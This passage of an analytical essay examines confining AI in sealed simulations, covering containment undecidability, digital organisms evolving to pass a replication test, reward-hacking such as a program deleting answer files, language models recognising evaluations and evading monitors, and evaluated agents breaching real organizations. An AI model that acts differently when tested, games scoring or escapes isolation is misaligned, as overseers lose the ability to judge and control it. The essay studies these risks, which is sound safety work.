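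Chalmers notes that many of the potential benefits of AI lie in giving it access to our world, so the experimenters would not get an AI they could use. They also couldn't tell from a count whether the creatures are benign. And if switching off a world of conscious beings is a form of genocide, not looking at them first doesn't make it acceptable.

### Why no test can check every program

Anyone who wants more than statistics from a simulation must eventually decide whether to let a simulated mind out. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) replied to Chalmers by defining an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", analyzing existing solutions and proposing a more secure protocol. He hoped the protocol might delay the harm from superintelligence while still letting people benefit from it, and he held that nobody should ever release a confined AI. Chalmers isn't sure he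 agrees, because someone will probably build an unconfined AI+ eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign. This argument supports release only if people can tell that a system is benign.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence in general. They imagine that experts have confined a superintelligence perfectly and are testing it to decide whether to let it out. The machine runs a program R on an input D, which is the state of the world. They define containment as requiring a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D will harm people. A controller then blocks the program if it will and allows it otherwise.

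Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for every program. A common way to prove this is to suppose that such a procedure exists. We could then write a program that takes any program's code and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If it would stop, ours runs forever, and if it wouldn't, ours stops. When we give our program its own code, it stops exactly if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the procedure can't exist.

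Alfonseca and colleagues then define a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and input I, runs T on I, and afterwards runs a routine that harms people. T has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T eventually stops. A procedure that could always determine whether a program will harm people could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

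For example, T could test the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. HaltHarm would then be harmful if and only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect harm test would have to settle it, along with many other questions in mathematics.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that T can't harm anyone while it runs in isolation, so it doesn't show whether a seal can hold. It also rules out only a test that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. The theorem still permits a test that approves only programs for which someone has found a proof of safety. Such a test would never approve a harmful program, though it might reject nearly every interesting one.

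### Particular systems

To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They conclude that predicting whether it will do harm requires predicting arbitrary programs. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research centre in Cambridge, objects that a machine with this ability need not use it, and that engineers could in principle build a machine that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, a pencil and a rubber is in effect a universal machine. If that were enough to make something impossible to contain, a prison could not hold a disciplined man who had these materials.

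CSER also distinguishes predicting what every program will do from predicting what a particular one will do. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have even verified that an operating system works as specified, which is much harder than checking a program that prints one line.

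One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. In 2021, they were known only for machines with fewer than five states, and the best five-state candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine that eventually stops runs longer. Its members had no general method, so they combined partial methods with separate proofs for the hardest machines.

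The example also shows how quickly the difficulty grows. Some six-state machines run for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping, and any useful AI is far more complicated. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a great potential source of risk. That worry is reasonable for a particular system, but it comes from the system's complexity, not from the halting problem.

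The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* calls containment impossible. The published 2021 version is more careful than its title, referring to "total containment" and adding that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as we like, though never zero. Even this is too pessimistic about programs simple enough for a complete proof. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem, although the text correctly states that no single algorithm can solve the problem.

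### Proofs about worlds and proofs about minds

Rice's theorem extends the halting result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) infers that no verifier can certify a sufficiently general AI as safe on every possible input. This inference has the same gap as the earlier argument, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs. The paper also notes that the theorem doesn't cover structural properties, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a computer can check without predicting what the program will do.

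Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that engineers should build safety into an AI's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. They propose that the architecture also guarantee the system stops after a finite number of steps. This removes the halting problem for that system but doesn't make the system harmless, since a program can do a lot of damage before it stops.

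The programmers of a simulated world can make it stop after a fixed number of steps and write it in a language with no instruction for sending anything outside. They could then prove that nothing the simulated creatures do will make the program send a message, however intelligent the creatures become. The proof would cover the program, but not the hardware it runs on or the people who read its results.

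The minds inside are much harder to verify than the simulation's program. CSER advises writing code that is easy to verify, but nobody writes the code of an evolved mind. Even in the Avida organism that evolved EQU, most of the instructions used for EQU also served simpler functions, and an evolved mind would probably be far more tangled. Engineers might therefore prove that the simulation is sealed in the narrow sense that its program sends nothing out, but still be unable to prove that its inhabitants are safe to release.

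## How far partial isolation can work

As a fallback, Chalmers suggests that an imperfect seal may still give us an initial period to study early AI and AI+ without giving them control over our world. This makes us safer only if the barrier holds during that period and what we see is a good guide to how the systems would behave outside. Experience with artificial evolution and language models is relevant to both conditions.

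### Why selection finds flaws in a simulator

A simulated creature's fitness depends on what the simulator calculates, even when that differs from what the programmer intended. If an error in the code raises a creature's score, its descendants spread just as they would if better legs had raised it, and the creature doesn't need to know that the error exists.

Evolution is also a very thorough way to test code. Suppose one newborn in a million has a mutation that exploits some error in the code. A programmer who checks 1,000 random creatures has about one chance in 1,000 of seeing it. But a population of 3,600 that replaces itself for 16,000 generations, as in the Avida experiment on EQU, produces about 58 million newborns. The mutation would appear about 58 times, and selection could then refine the exploit.

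*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In one, researchers were evolving soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with very few cells evolved, and the steps became so long that their undersides sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them back out, which gave them free energy that they used to vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum size and change how the simulator handled contact with the ground.

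That flaw helped the robots move around their simulated world but gave them no way out of it. Selection doesn't generally favor finding exits, because affecting our world doesn't help a creature leave more offspring. The exception is when a creature can affect something outside the simulation that determines its score. In a program-repair experiment that Lehman and colleagues also describe, each program was scored on how closely its output matched the right answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score. Because the deletion helped all the programs equally, it was more an accident than an adaptation. Still, a program with no intelligence had altered something the experimenters relied on to judge it.

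Programmers can prevent that kind of accident by denying the creatures' code any access to files, and they can easily notice and repair a flaw that provides free energy. Partial isolation therefore looks quite achievable for creatures without much intelligence. It gets harder when the creatures are clever enough to study the flaws in their physics and use them for their own purposes.

### Passing an inspection without knowing about inspectors

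Another of these accounts is about the second condition. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, without letting them evolve to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat at first, then began to rise. He found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received them.

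He changed the test so that its inputs were as random as those of ordinary life. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' replication, and the organisms then evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, which let some pass the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Repeating a test is of limited help because it can still miss rare misbehavior, and a single escape may be enough to defeat the isolation. A creature that misbehaves half the time has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten independent tests, but one that misbehaves 1 percent of the time passes all ten about 90 percent of the time.

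Ofria's organisms had no human data and didn't know anyone was watching. They behaved differently under test because their survival depended on the results. Keeping information about people out of a simulation therefore doesn't guarantee that experimenters will see how its inhabitants behave when they aren't being tested. Experimenters would also need to make some observations that never affect which inhabitants reproduce, which conflicts with Chalmers's suggestion of selecting for approved behavior.

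### Minds raised without human knowledge

Pretraining a language model, by contrast, breaks Chalmers's maxim "Minimize input" from the start, because the training text covers human psychology, computer networks and how people test AI. The model learns from all this before anyone can inspect it.

Keeping simulated minds ignorant of us also has drawbacks. Martin Budden, who thought such minds would see us as jailers, also argued in a comment on *The leakproof singularity* (2009) that a mind that evolved without contact with us might be too alien to interact with. He expected intelligence to evolve faster in a world that was not entirely virtual. A model trained on human text is at least familiar, since people can question it in their own language and recognize much of what it says.

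Jacob Cannell proposes a middle course in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. He would use deep learning, the method behind language models, but raise the agents in simulated sandboxes, or "simboxes". LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell aims to improve on the brain's mechanisms of empathy and altruism. Developers would build many agents, measure how they treated one another, and keep revising the designs.

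The earliest simboxes might be no more complex than Minecraft, and later ones could be fantasy worlds with their own history, books and magic. Cannell would allow in some information about us but filter out modern knowledge and anything else that didn't fit the world, so an agent might read about dragons but never about computers. Such an agent would have no reason to suspect a test, and the developers could see what it did after conquering its world, when it no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

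*Blog post review* (2022), on the Bayesian Investor blog, considers the idea potentially important. The main worry in online discussion of the proposal was a trade-off between making a simbox realistic enough to reveal an agent's values and secure enough to hold the agent. Another was that simboxes would not get enough computing power. This second worry has become more serious, because a developer who gives up human text loses the source of most of what current systems can do.

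Books written by people, even fantasy, contain a great deal about how people think, so a simbox with a library is much less sealed than a world in which creatures evolve their own culture. A simbox is also better at exposing bad values than at confirming good ones. An agent that becomes a tyrant has failed, but one that rules kindly may do so only because of what it believes about its world. Before it could be useful in our world, someone would have to teach it that its old world was an experiment, and its behavior in the simbox is weak evidence of how it would react.

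### How well language models recognize tests

Developers call the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers.

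They report the results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each company's closed-source family. In an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts by Needham and colleagues, the top overall score was 0.83. The scores from the two benchmarks are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues found that results depend on the choice of questions and on which model produced the transcripts.

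This shows what models can do when asked, not whether they wonder about it unprompted. Evidence from inside the models suggests that their internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use even when no one asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every case, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability grows with model size, following a power law in the open-weight models it covers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

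Reading what a model writes is becoming a poor way to find out whether it has noticed a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognized 80 percent of the evaluations as tests, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but it mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared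 with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that these figures don't measure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

OpenAI reports the same trend. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

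### What recognition does to behavior

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved worse in a safety evaluation than in similar situations during real use. One would expect the opposite from a model that notices a test. The evaluation tested whether agents respected warnings they came across while working, and the real cases came from anonymized records of OpenAI's coding tool.

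Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The gap between test and real use ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, but only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. What they thought the test was about seems to have mattered most:

| What the model took the test to be about | Success rate |
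|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions planted in its material (incorrect) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

These figures alone can't show that the guess caused the behavior, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when they told it the correct objective and fell when they told it a wrong one. They acknowledge that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

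A smaller experiment also fits the finding that a model's idea of the objective is what changes its behavior, although it seems at first to conflict with it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The line mentions what the benchmark measures as well as the fact that it is a benchmark, so it could have changed the model's idea of the objective. peralice describes the work as tentative and done in a couple of days.

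A system that recognizes a test can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what it guesses we are looking for. An inspector would find this harder to correct for than a steady bias. It also gives some support to Chalmers's rule about input, because a mind that had never read about AI safety would find it much harder to guess our aims. But Ofria's organisms show that selection can fit behavior to a test without such knowledge, if the same test is used often enough.

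### When systems under test reached real organizations

The barriers around language models have failed too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of which dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation would score them. If so, this resembles the case of the program that deleted the answer files, except that these agents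 could reason about the scoring and look for information about it well beyond their own environment.

After such disclosures, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. Other systems have tried to get past their limits without reaching anyone. For example, Infobae reports that OpenAI's automated auditors caught models trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data.

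None of these systems was in a sealed simulation. Software can reach a company's computers only if some network path leads there, and a program that simulates a world doesn't need one. The Anthropic models got out of misconfigured environments, so their escape doesn't show how strong a correct barrier would have been. The Hugging Face case is worse for the developer, because large numbers of agents got around isolation that was supposed to be in place. In both cases the systems had learned about computer networks from human text, and people had asked them to practice hacking.

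The cases are good evidence that competent organizations make mistakes with isolation, and these mistakes are hard to avoid when an organization runs so many environments. If one environment in 1,000 is accidentally connected to the outside, a developer who sets up 1,000 of them has a 63 percent chance of making at least one such mistake. An experimenter who re-ran evolution might use a single program for every world and could check it far more carefully. That advantage disappears if the experimenter keeps connecting new tools to the simulation to study it.

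The two cases neither strengthen nor weaken Chalmers's argument about AI++. He thought that a superintelligence would escape by influencing the people who watch it, and neither case depended on persuading a human to let the system out. Someone who agrees with Chalmers can say that if weaker systems escape through ordinary mistakes, a superintelligence would hardly need to persuade anyone, though a doubter can reply that ordinary mistakes can be fixed.

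His more hopeful claim, about early systems, has some support from another OpenAI case. A model the company had built to work autonomously for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that earlier evaluations had missed, including when it hit the limits of its sandbox. In an account quoted in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI says it noticed because it had limited and monitored internal use. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what had happened, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI adds that doing better on these evaluations led to safer behavior in actual use.

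Chalmers recommends roughly this procedure of restricting the system, watching it, and loosening the restrictions gradually. The account comes from a company with an interest in showing that its methods work. The unwanted behavior was also visible in this case, and the same procedure would be much less effective against a system that behaved well until it had more freedom.

### What experimenters may do to the inhabitants

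Besides the danger to us, artificial evolution discards nearly every creature it creates, which matters a great deal if those creatures are conscious. Suppose a simulation repeats the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, with a million creatures alive at a time and a new generation every 20 years. About 300 billion creatures would live and die in a single run.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer "mind crime". He thinks it would be especially hard to avoid if people used a process like natural selection to create humanlike intelligence, because natural selection has involved an enormous amount of suffering. A designer could avoid some of this suffering by controlling births and leaving out predators, famine and disease, since selection requires only that some creatures have more offspring than others.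 But a simulated world without hardship might also lack the problems that made intelligence useful.

Deaths are harder to eliminate. If the designer let every creature keep living after its turn to reproduce, the population would grow with each generation, and a run of 16,000 generations would take about 8,000 times as much computation. Storing the creatures as inactive files would take much less computation, but a mind that nobody ever restarts is not obviously better off than a dead one.

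Chalmers considers switching off a conscious population a form of genocide. He suggests slowing the simulation's clock instead and working on other systems in the meantime. The inhabitants would notice nothing, because their thoughts would slow down along with everything else, and we would have more time to decide what to do. If a civilization is developing a billion times faster than ours, slowing it to our speed gives us years to consider events that would otherwise take a fraction of a second.

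Slowing the simulation works less well as a substitute for a decision. Suppose the experimenters run it at ordinary speed for a year, then make it ten times slower each year. Its inhabitants will experience 1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … years, which never exceeds about 1.11, however long the computer runs. Their world has no future beyond that point, even though nobody has switched it off. Slowing also doesn't help inhabitants who are suffering, since they go through the same experiences over a longer period of our time.

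How experimenters should treat simulated creatures depends on whether the creatures would be conscious, which nobody knows how to test. Some philosophers think consciousness requires a biological brain, in which case experimenters could treat the creatures as they liked. Chalmers thinks the right organization is enough. He asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with computer components that do exactly the same job. The person would behave normally throughout, so if consciousness faded gradually, they would sincerely insist that nothing had changed while they were losing it. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. He finds both outcomes much less plausible than consciousness remaining.

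This argument is fairly good for a faithful copy of a human brain but weaker for evolved creatures. Their minds need not be organized like ours, so there may be no conscious person to begin the replacement with. They might solve problems as well as we do but have no experiences, or have experiences we would fail to recognize. The argument applies most directly to a simulation detailed enough to contain brains like ours, which is also the kind most likely to repeat what evolution did.

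A watcher who thinks the simulation's inhabitants may be conscious, and sees them suffering, has a moral reason to intervene or let them out, which weakens the barrier. Chalmers worried about minds that understood human psychology well enough to exploit it, but creatures that don't know humans exist could also lead a decent person to do this just by being in pain.
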